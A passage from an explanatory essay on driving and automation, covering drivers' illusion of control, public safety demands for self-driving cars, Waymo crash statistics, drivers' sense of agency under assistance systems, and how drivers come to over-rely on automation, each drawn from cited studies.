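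The drivers gave the lowest ratings and the video observers the highest. That difference was statistically significant, but the observers not only lacked control, they weren't in a car at all. Comparing drivers with passengers is fairer, and that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.075). With such small groups, a few unusually nervous passengers could have produced it. The drivers were also older than the passengers (41 on average, compared with 34) and had held a licence about eight years longer.

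The three groups differed significantly at only four of the 13 places, all on straight roads with good visibility. Even there, drivers' and passengers' ratings did not differ significantly. On bends, hills and narrow stretches, where control would seem to matter most, all three groups gave similar ratings. Starkey and Charlton suggest that drivers felt less safe on these stretches because the task was harder, and passengers because they had to rely on someone else to do it. They note that passengers sometimes press an imaginary brake pedal.

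The drivers' lower ratings may also have been accurate, because the drivers, unlike the passengers, could slow down until they felt comfortable. Starkey and Charlton didn't record how the participants drove at the rating points, so we can't tell whether the drivers were really safer there or only felt safer.

The illusion of control would not lead us to expect the result of another experiment. In *Assessment of Speed Choice During High Speed Horizontal Curves*, Dow, Brennan and Parkinson (2018) took people round two bends on a Pennsylvania test track in a minivan. Participants sat in the passenger seat throughout. On the first runs, the driver held a constant speed between 40 and 55 mph, and participants pressed a brake pedal if they wanted to slow down. On later runs, participants chose the speed themselves, using a gaming accelerator and brake. The driver heard their commands as beeps through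 an earphone and followed them while still steering. The researchers asked for the highest speed at which participants felt comfortable.

On the tighter bend, 18 of the 25 people in the analysis chose an average speed below one they had accepted as passengers. Nobody objected to a speed as a passenger and then chose a higher one. On the wider bend, seven people chose a lower speed than they had accepted, which is few enough to be due to chance.

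Dow and colleagues also compared their results with a study by Tan (2005), in which passengers had no control over the speed. On the tighter bend, half the responses in Tan's study would be "uncomfortable" at about 50 mph, whereas the median speed people chose for themselves was about 42 mph. But Tan used a different car and different drivers, and Dow's minivan had a faulty transmission that made it lurch at low speeds. The comparison within the minivan is more convincing because the vehicle and driver stayed the same.

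The researchers left out three people who had held the accelerator fully down for an entire run. They were presumably the participants most willing to go fast, so excluding them made the group look more cautious. Even counting them, 18 of 28 people chose a lower speed on the tighter bend than they had accepted as passengers.

Dow and colleagues think that people may be more careful when they feel responsible for the speed, and that passengers leave this responsibility to the driver. They warn that people may come to trust a computer-driven car in the same way. But the participants controlled only the speed, not the steering, and had to work the pedals through another person. This gave them good reason to leave a wide margin, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave with full control.

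The passengers' trust in the driver may explain why this result differs from Horswill and McKenna's. People who imagined being passengers in the video experiment knew nothing about their driver's abilities, whereas those on the test track sat beside someone who had practised there for hours at high speed. How safe a passenger feels probably depends on who is driving as well as on the passenger's lack of control.

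### When is feeling safer at the wheel an illusion?

A driver who slows down for a wet bend reduces the risk, whereas choosing a lottery ticket has no influence on the draw, so any confidence that comes from choosing it is misplaced. Clark and Wohl make a similar distinction in gambling, noting that poker players often overestimate their skill, but that skill does affect who wins, so their belief in control isn't entirely an illusion.

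People can reasonably feel safer driving than being driven by someone who is tired or less skilled. The feeling becomes an illusion when it exceeds the real difference in risk. Suppose a trip carries a crash risk of 1 in 100,000 with a friend at the wheel and 1 in 120,000 if the passenger drives instead. The passenger would be wrong to feel ten times safer driving, because taking the wheel lowers the risk by only a sixth, which justifies feeling slightly safer.

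If a couple share the driving equally on the same roads and each feels safer at the wheel, at least one of them is wrong, because they can't both be the safer driver. In a large group of people who take turns driving one another, every crash a driver has is also a crash for the passenger, so on average their risk is also the same in both seats. If they all expect fewer crashes when driving, as McKenna's participants did, some of them must be wrong. In real life, though, people don't swap seats at random, and some may mostly be passengers on riskier trips, such as late at night.

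Drivers could also feel too safe without overrating their skill, because they can't worry about a hazard they haven't noticed. Suppose a lorry brakes ahead on 100 occasions and the driver notices in time on 98 of them. The passenger can't tell whether the driver has noticed, so they feel a little uneasy every time. The driver feels safe every time, including the two occasions when they haven't noticed it braking, so the passenger's slight unease matches the risk better than the driver's calm. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

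Drivers would clearly be under an illusion if they felt protected from a crash that no driver could prevent, such as being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. DeJoy's results suggest that drivers partly recognise the limits of their control, since they were less optimistic about accidents they considered less controllable. DeJoy still concluded that people persistently overestimate their control. To confirm that, researchers would have to compare how much control people think they have over each kind of crash with how much they really have.

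People's choices may be more revealing than their ratings. Someone who insists on driving when another person would drive more safely is accepting extra risk to keep control. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite research by Klein and Kunda (1994) in which people preferred controllable risks to less dangerous uncontrollable ones, because they thought they were better than others at controlling the outcome.

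## How much safer than a human driver do people want an automated car to be?

Most people want an automated car to be much safer than the average driver, and safer than they believe their own driving to be, before they will ride in it. In studies in China and South Korea, participants wanted it to be four to five times as safe as a car with a human driver. This research is about cars that need no supervising driver, so anyone who rides in one gives up all control. Refusing to ride in a car that really would be safer is a form of disuse.

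### What people ask for

Public debate often holds that self-driving cars should be "safer than a human driver". Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, points out that this has to mean safer than the average driver, because the comparison relies on crash data for whole populations. In an online survey of US drivers, most said a self-driving car would have to be safer than they rated their own driving before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one. Most set the same condition for buying one, if cost and everything else were equal, and for allowing such cars on public roads.

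People deciding whether to ride in or buy an automated car have reason to compare it with their own driving, which it would replace. That comparison is less relevant to whether the cars should be allowed on public roads, because most of them would replace other people's driving, which the respondents generally thought worse than their own. Replacing those other drivers with cars that drove better than they did would make the roads safer for a respondent, even if the cars drove worse than the respondent.

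Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, measured how much safer people wanted self-driving cars to be. In the first of two nationally representative US surveys, 1,745 people imagined a trip with a ride-hailing company. Half set the minimum safety they would accept from a self-driving car, and half set the minimum they would accept from a human driver. They answered on a slider from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

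The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, whereas in most of Elvik's accident data the safer majority were only 10 to 20% safer than the mean. People who rated themselves higher also demanded a safer car. Some of that link may come from the method, because anyone who tends to push sliders to the right would give high answers to both questions.

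### Why a safer car can look more dangerous

Buyers who overrate their own driving can reject an automated car that is safer than they are, even if they reason correctly. Suppose the car has 10% fewer crashes than the average driver, so its risk is 0.9 times the average. A buyer who believes their own risk is 30% below average puts it at 0.7, so the car seems 29% riskier to them than driving themselves (0.9/0.7 = 1.29). If the buyer is actually an average driver, switching to the car would cut their risk by 10%.

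The table repeats the calculation for safer cars and more confident buyers. A figure above 1 means the car looks more dangerous to buyers than their own driving.

| Buyer's belief about their own risk | Car 10% safer than average | Car 50% safer | Car 82% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 30% below average | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 66% below average | 2.65 | 1.47 | 0.53 |

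The last row treats the median answer from Shariff and colleagues' survey as a belief about personal risk. Someone with that belief would turn down a car that crashes half as often as the average driver. Bonnefon reports in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that 93% of respondents thought they were at least 10% safer than the average driver. On safety grounds alone, hardly any of them would see a reason to buy the 10% safer car.

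### Overrated skill or distrust of machines?

People may also hold a machine to a higher standard than a person. Psychologists call reluctance to use an algorithm that performs at least as well as a human "algorithm aversion". Shariff and colleagues tested for it by comparing one group's acceptance of a self-driving car with another's acceptance of a human driver. Both groups would be passengers, so a wish to be at the wheel can't explain any difference between them. When the car and the driver were both 75% or 90% safer than average, fewer people accepted the car. At 50%, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

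Shariff and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,925 people recruited online to test whether inflated self-ratings cause the high demands. They told half the participants about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one example. All participants then ranked their own safety among US drivers and set the minimum rank they would accept from either a self-driving car or a human driver.

The explanation lowered people's average self-rating from safer than 73% of drivers to safer than 61%. It also lowered what they demanded from a human driver, but had no detectable effect on what they demanded from a self-driving car. Across the whole experiment, people wanted the car to be safer than 79% of drivers on average, compared with 68% for a human. (A car that is safer than 79% of drivers need not have 79% fewer crashes. How many fewer depends on how widely drivers differ in risk.)

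If overrated skill were the main reason for the demands on cars, those demands should have fallen too. The team's second national survey, of 896 people, also suggests that it is not the main reason. This survey used ranks as well. In Shariff and colleagues' statistical model of the answers, people who rated themselves above the 75% mark had about half the odds of accepting a self-driving car at that level as people who rated themselves below it. Their odds of accepting a human driver at that level were only a fifth as high. Self-ratings therefore predicted demands on human drivers much better than demands on cars. In the survey that used accidents instead of ranks, they predicted both about equally well.

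Distrust probably explains much of the rest. *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* (2020), which reports the Chinese and South Korean studies, compared people's responses to a self-driving car and an equally safe human-driven car. People accepted less risk from the self-driving car because they trusted it less, not because it aroused more negative feelings. Lower trust and negative feelings both helped explain why they were less willing to ride in it.

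Self-ratings seem to matter more when people choose how much automation they want for themselves and for others. Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found in *Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others* that Americans preferred less automation in their own cars than in other people's, both in a nationally representative sample of 580 and in a repeat with 193. According to a summary of the research, *We Think We're Better Drivers Than Autonomous Vehicles*, about 77% of participants rated themselves above automated vehicles. On average, people chose about Level 2 for themselves and Level 3 for others.

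In a further experiment, 803 people rated their preference for fully automated vehicles at 40 out of 100 for themselves and 52 for others. Agarwal and colleagues found that people's higher opinion of their own driving explained the difference, rather than their opinion of the cars, which they thought equally capable whoever was riding. This fits with Shariff and colleagues' experiment if distrust makes people wary of self-driving cars in general and a high opinion of their own driving makes them warier of riding in one themselves.

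People also have selfish reasons to want more automation for others. A driver who enjoys driving might keep driving while hoping everyone else's car becomes safer. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, a 2026 paper on attitudes to AI driving, cites a finding that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. Pedestrians and cyclists are exposed to drivers' mistakes and would not have to give up driving themselves.

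The average preference for Level 2 may help explain why confident drivers might rely too much on automation. People who think they drive better than an automated car may reject one that replaces them and choose one that leaves them in charge. But in a Level 2 car they spend much of their time supervising rather than driving, and being good at driving doesn't make someone good at supervising. No experiment here followed people from their stated preference to their behaviour on the road, so this explanation is only a possibility.

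### Does waiting for safer cars cost lives?

If regulators held automated cars back until they were as safe as the public wants, people might die in crashes that less safe cars would have avoided. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, modelled this trade-off under 500 sets of assumptions. In one scenario from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070.

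In the model, introducing the cars early saves more lives in the long term under every set of assumptions, partly because the benefit starts sooner and partly because the cars improve faster when they drive more miles. Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving start-up at the time, though RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.

The philosophy paper *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* argues that driving oneself will be wrong once fully automated cars are available, because it will be comparable to driving drunk today. The argument applies only to Level 5 cars, which do not yet exist.

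A car that is 10% safer than the average driver could still increase the risk for people who really are safer than average. Bonnefon imagines self-driving cars that kill five people over a distance in which human drivers would have killed seven. Some of the five might have survived if they had been driving themselves. This is a good reason not to force everyone into such a car, but a weaker reason to keep it off the market, because safe drivers could keep driving while worse drivers switched to the car. But most people believe they are among those who should keep driving.

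People may also reasonably want control over a risk they bear. A driver can slow down in fog or stay at home when tired, and might value that freedom enough to accept a slightly higher risk. We let people make similar choices when they ride a motorcycle or climb mountains. However, drivers also endanger passengers, pedestrians and other motorists, who gain nothing from the driver's sense of control. The safer an automated car is than a human driver, the harder it is to justify imposing the extra risk on them.

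A third reason for caution is that early safety figures are uncertain. At 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the human rate that the driverless taxi company Waymo uses for comparison, human drivers would have about 400 such crashes in 106 million miles. Chance typically moves that count by about 20 in either direction, so the 40 fewer crashes of a 10% safer car would be only just distinguishable from chance. Fatal crashes are much rarer, and Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that establishing a car's relative safety would take billions of miles. A buyer who hears that a new car is 10% safer therefore has good reason to doubt the number, and may ask for 50% to allow for error.

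RAND's model also depends on the public continuing to accept the cars. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and suggested that the right time to introduce the cars was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger note that single crashes did help to end Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes. Bonnefon adds that people may travel more when they don't have to drive. If self-driving cars cut deaths from seven to five per billion miles but people travelled twice as far, ten people would die for every seven who die now.

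### Waymo's crash record

The debate was largely hypothetical in 2017, but there is now a large body of evidence from Waymo's taxis. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The rates for all injury crashes were 0.67 and 3.77 per million miles, or about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000.

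These figures count injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the taxi, regardless of fault. Waymo adjusted the human rate to match the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and increased it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the increase for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo also couldn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Waymo has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

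Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made their own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. They read the crash reports and judged which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and the institute puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage, but their different method gave almost the same result for injuries.

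Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so switching would reduce a sober and attentive driver's risk of an injury crash by less than 82%. A separate rate for sober drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive. But to be safer than Waymo's taxis, a driver would need to have injury crashes at less than a fifth of the average rate, and few people could have good evidence that they do. Waymo's use of newer cars doesn't seem to explain much of the difference. The company cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its taxis had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

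Waymo's taxis are about 5.6 times as safe as the human benchmark on injury crashes, which is safer than the Chinese and South Korean participants asked for. At least on city streets, a car can now meet many of the public's demands, which Shariff and colleagues called potentially unrealistic in 2021. The surveys measured what people said about imaginary cars, so they may not predict whether people will accept real ones. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers quickly becoming comfortable, and then perhaps trusting the car too much.

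Waymo's taxis are Level 4 vehicles, so nobody in the car has to watch the road, although the software can request information from remote staff in unusual situations. The crash figures measure how safely the automation drives without a supervisor on board. They are little help in judging a Level 2 system such as BlueCruise, whose safety also depends on the driver, and they give someone using it no reason to look away from the road. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that supervising a Level 2 system is monotonous enough to wear down a driver's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

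## What happens to the sense of control when the car does the steering?

People usually feel less in control when a machine takes over part of a task, but they can still feel in control when it helps a great deal, if it does what they were trying to do. Some researchers think that drivers who lose this feeling will stop watching the road and rely too much on the car. The evidence for this is weak. It comes mostly from simulators and computer tasks, and some of it suggests the opposite.

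### The feeling of causing something

In psychology, the "sense of agency" is the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. A driver has it when they turn the wheel and see the bonnet swing left. Unlike the illusion of control, this feeling is often correct.

Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, review the main explanation of the sense of control, the comparator account. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the person will see and feel, then compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the event; if not, the feeling weakens. A driver whose car turns less than expected because lane centring is pushing back should therefore sense that something else is steering.

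The comparator account explains people's sense of control over their own bodies well, but their sense of control over outside objects less well. In an experiment described by Wen and colleagues, people felt some control over another person's movements if they first heard instructions describing those movements, although their brains had sent no command. People also report strong control when they achieve their goal, even if the individual movements don't go as predicted. Wen and colleagues therefore suggest that the important comparison in a partly automated car is between where the car goes and where the driver meant it to go. If so, a driver who wants to stay in lane could feel in control while the car does most of the steering, and lose that feeling when the car resists a move to give a cyclist more room.

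The simplest way to measure agency is to ask people how much control they felt, for instance on a scale from 1 to 7. But people who notice that a researcher is changing the conditions tend to give each condition a different rating, even if they feel about as much control in all of them.

Intentional binding is an indirect measure that avoids this problem. In the original method, a person presses a key, hears a tone a quarter of a second later, and reports where a fast-moving clock hand was when one of the two happened. People place the key press later and the tone earlier than they do when either occurs alone, so the two seem closer together. The effect disappears if the finger movement is involuntary. In a simpler version, people estimate the length of the interval.

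Researchers disagree about whether binding measures agency. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which binding was equally strong with and without an intentional action, once the sights and sounds matched. *Intentional Binding Merely A Procedural Confound* reports reproducing the usual result, then keeping the actions and events the same and changing only whether people felt responsible for the outcome. People's ratings of agency differed, but binding did not. Two events may seem closer together in time when one appears to cause the other, whoever is responsible.

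### An autopilot with four settings

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both measures to study what happens as a machine takes over more of a job. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in aircraft control, watched a simulated plane follow its route. In each trial, another aircraft appeared in its path. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the conflict was resolved, and participants estimated the delay.

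At the lowest setting, participants chose the heading, entered it and engaged the command themselves. At the second, the computer chose the heading, and at the third, the computer also entered it. At the highest setting, the computer did all three steps and participants only watched. After nine trials at each setting, participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

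The ratings fell with every step the computer took over. The estimated delays also grew, as expected if binding weakens along with agency. The researchers correlated the two measures across the four settings for each person, and the average was −0.84. But at the shortest delay, the setting had no significant effect on the estimates.

The lower ratings are to be expected, because participants caused less at each step. Their estimates of the delay are more informative. At three of the four settings, participants pressed the same button and waited for the same message, yet the delay seemed longer when the computer had chosen the heading. Whether they pressed a button can't explain that difference. But working out a heading may also leave people more alert than only pressing a button does, and alertness could affect how they judge time.

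*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports a similar trade-off with robots that help people handle objects. When the robot had more autonomy, people performed better but felt less agency.

### When help doesn't reduce the feeling

People seem to keep their sense of agency more easily when they act continuously, as in steering, than when they choose a heading and press a button. In two experiments reported in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) asked 60 adults to use a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. Participants were not told that a computer was reducing their error. With 33% automation, the cursor was a third closer to the centre than the joystick alone would have put it, and with full automation it stayed at the centre whatever the person did.

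People felt more in control with 33% automation than with none. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their ratings did not differ significantly from those with no automation. They felt less in control than with no automation only at 95% and above.

Ueda and colleagues explain this with a version of the comparator account. When the computer helps a little, people can't easily tell the cursor's movement from the one they predicted, so they credit themselves with the good result. When it does nearly everything, the mismatch is too obvious for them to do this. The help doesn't seem to need to be secret, though secrecy may have contributed. Wen and colleagues' review describes a game in which people felt more in control when a computer ignored their wrong commands, even when they knew about the help.

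The 90% figure is not a safe limit for cars. Participants had to keep moving the joystick or the cursor vanished, so the task was more like lane centring with hands on the wheel than hands-free driving. A hands-free driver makes no steering movements to compare with the car's.

Yun, Wen and colleagues had ten people steer a car along the centre of its lane at a fixed 60 km/h in a driving simulator in Tokyo (*Investigating the Relationship between Assisted Driver's SoA and EEG*). On some runs, a program corrected the steering when the car drifted. On others, the program did all the steering and the wheel had no effect. Nobody told participants which was which. On average, they felt less in control on both kinds of run than when they steered unaided.

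But five of the ten felt about as much in control when the program did everything as when they were really steering. Yun and colleagues think these people probably didn't notice that the program was steering, because it had the same goal as they did. The two participants without a driving licence were especially likely to make this mistake. The researchers also recorded brain activity, hoping to find a way to measure a driver's sense of agency without asking questions, but found no significant difference between the three kinds of run.

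Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) then tested braking assistance in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*. Nineteen young men drove at about 60 km/h until another car cut in 30 metres ahead and suddenly slowed. In half of the 40 trials, the system began braking a tenth of a second later, compared with about seven tenths for a person. The drivers didn't know the system existed. They felt equally in control with and without it, and their average ratings were above 5 out of 7 in every condition.

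They also rated their own driving more highly when the system helped. Their speed afterwards was steadier, but this was partly the car's doing. Such assistance might make drivers overrate their own skill even more, although the experiment didn't test whether the effect lasts beyond a single trial. The system braked for at most four seconds and did what any driver would have wanted, so the result doesn't extend to a car that steers for an hour. Toyota's research institute funded the study and employed one of its authors.

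### Sharing the wheel or taking turns

A car can share the steering with its driver in two main ways. In continuous shared steering, both apply force to the wheel all the time, and the driver can feel through it what the car is about to do. When they take turns, the car steers alone until the driver pushes firmly enough to take over, and it resumes once the driver eases off.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types of steering with 24 drivers in a simulator in Delft. The drivers travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way road and repeatedly overtook slower traffic. Each driver made four trips with each type of steering. On every trip, the automation failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards them without warning. The researchers had told the drivers that the system could make mistakes and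 that they would have to intervene.

Drivers reacted sooner and kept a larger time margin before a potential collision when they shared the steering. They also gave higher ratings for having enough control, though the researchers had not predicted this and treat it as exploratory. The difference in reaction times may be partly an artefact, because the researchers identified the driver's response differently in the two modes. The time margin doesn't have this problem, but the evidence for its increase is weaker (p = 0.03).

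After allowing for the type of steering and other aspects of the driving, George and colleagues found that drivers reacted more slowly on trips where they rated their control higher (p = 0.01). They had expected faster reactions. The result counts against the idea that drivers who feel in control stay alert, which the previous finding seemed to support.

A driver's feeling of control is a poor guide to how quickly they will catch a mistake. George and colleagues suggest that a driver who reacts late has to make a larger correction, and so feels more in control. Drivers rated their control after each trip, so a large, late correction could have raised their ratings. Feeling in control may also make drivers complacent, but then shared steering, which increased that feeling, should have slowed their reactions.

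Drivers rated their feeling of responsibility highly with both types of steering, with no significant difference between the two. They may have felt responsible because they knew it was their job to intervene, however much control they felt they had. In written answers, some said they felt more responsible in dangerous situations or because they didn't trust the system. Others felt less responsible on a quiet, straight road. One driver felt less responsible when the shared steering seemed to force a move on them, and another felt less responsible when the car steered alone and they were no longer handling the wheel.

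*Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a 33-participant simulator study of how drivers and Level 3 cars hand control to each other. It covers the drivers' sense of agency, perceived danger, trust in the car and agreement with its decisions to hand over control. These need to be measured separately because a driver can object to the timing of a handover without feeling any loss of control.

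### Does losing the sense of agency cause over-reliance?

Wen and colleagues argue in their review that automation may lead drivers to monitor the road less and respond late or not at all, because it reduces their sense of agency and people pay less attention to things they don't control. They suggest that drivers who don't feel in control may treat a Level 2 system as if it were Level 3.

Evidence supports parts of this argument. Berberian's and Yun's experiments support the link between automation and agency, at least when people notice the automation. In laboratory tasks, people pay more attention to objects they can control better. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which drivers took longer to brake in an emergency with cruise control on than when they controlled the speed themselves. In another study they cite, drivers' gaze and steering became less closely related as automation increased.

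None of this shows that the loss of agency causes the inattention. Wen and colleagues attribute the slower braking to drivers being less prepared to move and having to switch tasks, which would delay them however much control they felt. Automation could reduce agency and attention separately. Drivers may also stop watching because they have seen the system work many times and trust it, even if their sense of agency is intact.

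To test the claim, researchers would have to vary drivers' sense of agency without changing the automation, then measure where the drivers look. *Task-Based AR-HUD in Autonomous Driving*, a Level 3 study, comes fairly close. A display in the driver's view of the road prompted drivers to approve the car's manoeuvres, and both their sense of agency and their attention to the road increased. But having to approve an overtaking manoeuvre gives drivers a reason to look at the road, so the task itself may have increased their attention.

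### Less control, less risk?

In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) found that people took fewer risks in a gambling task when a machine acted for them. We might expect the opposite if people rely too much on automation because they have lost their sense of agency. Participants inflated a balloon on a screen, earning a hundredth of a yuan per pump. They could stop and keep the money at any point, but they earned nothing for a balloon that burst. Each balloon was set to burst at a random point, so every further pump risked the money earned on it.

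In the first experiment, 55 people played a manual version, in which they pressed a key for every pump, and an automated one, in which the computer kept pumping until they stopped it. On balloons that didn't burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer. The difference was medium-sized (d = 0.55, a little over half a standard deviation).

People may have stopped earlier in the automated version to leave themselves a margin, rather than because of their sense of agency. They would lose the money unless they pressed the key in time, whereas doing nothing in the manual version was safe. The people choosing the minivan's speed in Dow and colleagues' experiment may also have been leaving themselves a margin.

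The second experiment, with 43 people, removed this difference by having the computer do all the pumping at every setting and varying only how the pumping started. Participants felt least in control when the pumping started by itself, and more in control when they pressed a key to start it, especially if they could choose when. In the third experiment, with 51 people, participants always started the pumping themselves, but a warning sometimes flashed when the balloon was about halfway to bursting.

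| What Chen and Zhang varied | Felt control (1 to 7) | Pumps on unburst balloons |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping starts by itself | 3.77 | 20.5 |
| Computer sets the key and the moment | 4.10 | 21.2 |
| Computer sets only the key | 4.58 | 21.7 |
| Warning on 20% of balloons | 3.46 | 32.5 |
| Warning on 50% of balloons | 3.72 | 34.6 |
| Warning on 80% of balloons | 3.91 | 37.4 |

In both experiments, people who felt more in control pumped more. Chen and Zhang calculated that agency completely mediated the effect in the second experiment, meaning the setting changed risk-taking only by changing how much control people felt. This conclusion is too strong. Participants rated their control after each balloon, so a long, successful run of pumps may have made them feel in control, rather than the feeling leading them to pump more. The analysis also pooled balloons from all participants, so bold people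 who generally feel in control could have produced some of the link. When participants chose both the key and the moment, their sense of control rose further, to 5.12, but the number of pumps did not differ significantly from the other settings.

The experiment with warnings resembles partial automation more closely, because it varied how reliable the help was. More reliable warnings made people feel more in control and take the balloons further. Much of the extra pumping was probably sensible, since a warning meant that the balloon could take roughly as many pumps again. In Chen and Zhang's model, agency accounted for only about a fifth of the effect. They also cite an experiment in which people felt more agency when the automation was less reliable. They suggest that the results differ because the automation in that experiment gave false alarms, whereas theirs failed to give some warnings.

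These results don't refute the claim about over-reliance, because choosing a risk is different from failing to watch for one. Participants could see the balloon the whole time, and their only task was to decide when to stop. A driver who follows another car too closely makes a similar choice. But a driver whose attention drifts after an hour of lane centring doesn't decide how to respond to a stopped car, because they don't see it. Losing the sense of agency could make the same person more cautious about risks they are thinking about and less likely to notice others.

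Looking down at a phone can involve both a decision to take one's eyes off the road and a failure to see what happens there. If the balloon results apply, someone who feels less in control should be more reluctant to pick up the phone. If Wen and colleagues are right, that person will pay less attention to the road anyway. Researchers would need to record both the decision to look away and how well the driver monitors the road to find out which effect is larger.

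### Evidence from real roads

Wen and colleagues wrote in their 2021 braking study that it was still unknown how driving assistance affects drivers' sense of agency in real driving. George and colleagues' study and the 2026 study of Level 3 transfers also used simulators, where a mistake can't hurt anyone.

Studies on real roads have examined related questions. *Who's in charge?* used a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a person secretly does the work of the automation, to study how perceived control affects drivers' sense of responsibility. The car appeared to offer both Level 2 and Level 4 automation, and drivers had trouble working out who was in charge. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* reports signs of complacency and over-trust in video of people driving a Tesla on Autopilot. This evidence is about behaviour and doesn't show whether those drivers had lost their sense of agency.

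In interviews reported in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), some owners of partly automated cars found it predictable when the car handed back control, while others found it frightening. One described flinching, grabbing the wheel and taking over without meaning to. These accounts come from real driving, but they rely on memory and include no measure of attention.

A driver's sense of control is hard to measure on the road. Intentional binding requires a delay between action and effect, which would be dangerous in a car's steering, and asking drivers to rate their sense of control interrupts their driving. Wen and colleagues propose introducing a small disturbance and checking whether the driver corrects it, on the assumption that only drivers who still feel in control will do so. But an attentive driver might correct it without feeling in control, so researchers would need to measure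 attention separately to test whether attention causes the sense of control or the reverse.

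## How do drivers come to rely on automation too much?

Drivers come to rely on automation too much mainly because it nearly always works. Their trust grows as they drive without trouble, and watching the road brings no visible benefit, so they look away more often and for longer. When the system fails, they may be looking away, or watching the road but waiting for the car to act. Researchers have observed most of these steps on test tracks and public roads, though usually in small groups of drivers. There is little evidence on whether people who overrate their own driving are more likely to rely on automation too much.

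### Why looking away seems harmless

Suppose a commuter drives 12,000 miles a year with lane centring and adaptive cruise control on, and habitually looks away from the road a fifth of the time. Once every 20,000 miles, the car does something that will cause a crash unless the commuter steps in. If these failures are unrelated to where the commuter is looking, one will coincide with a glance away only once every 100,000 miles, or about once every eight years. In the meantime, glancing at the phone lets the commuter read a message right away, while watching the road is dull, and nothing bad happens in either case.

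A driver who looks down for several seconds in a car without lane centring may look up to find the car drifting towards the line. Lane centring makes such frights rare, so drivers have less reason to stop looking down.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) describe this kind of adaptation as developing over time from a person's experience with the system. Parasuraman and Riley had already listed reliability, consistency and workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation.

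Besides trusting automation too much, drivers struggle to monitor it because people find it hard to keep watching for rare events, even when they try. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional irregular jumps. Their accuracy fell after half an hour, and in later versions of the test it fell after 15 minutes, according to Scientific American. Motorway driving is more varied than watching a clock, but the events drivers must watch for are far rarer than Mackworth's jumps. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, told the magazine that a driver has only one second to react when something appears in front of the car.

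A driver whose vigilance declines in this way should start each trip alert and become less attentive as it goes on, whereas a complacent driver may look away as soon as the system is on, because of what happened on earlier trips. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, an MIT study, recorded where 16 Tesla owners looked on free-flowing highways. Immediately after switching on Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, the owners looked down and at the centre console more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Fatigue can't explain such an immediate change. The owners may have learned to trust the system on earlier trips, or they may have switched it on because they wanted to do something else.

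### What 20,000 clean miles can show

A long record without failures feels like strong evidence that a system is safe, but it rules out less than most people would guess. Suppose the system has a probability *p* of failing dangerously in any one mile, and that failures are independent of each other. The probability of *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. A driver with a clean record can then ask how high the failure rate could be before such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so:

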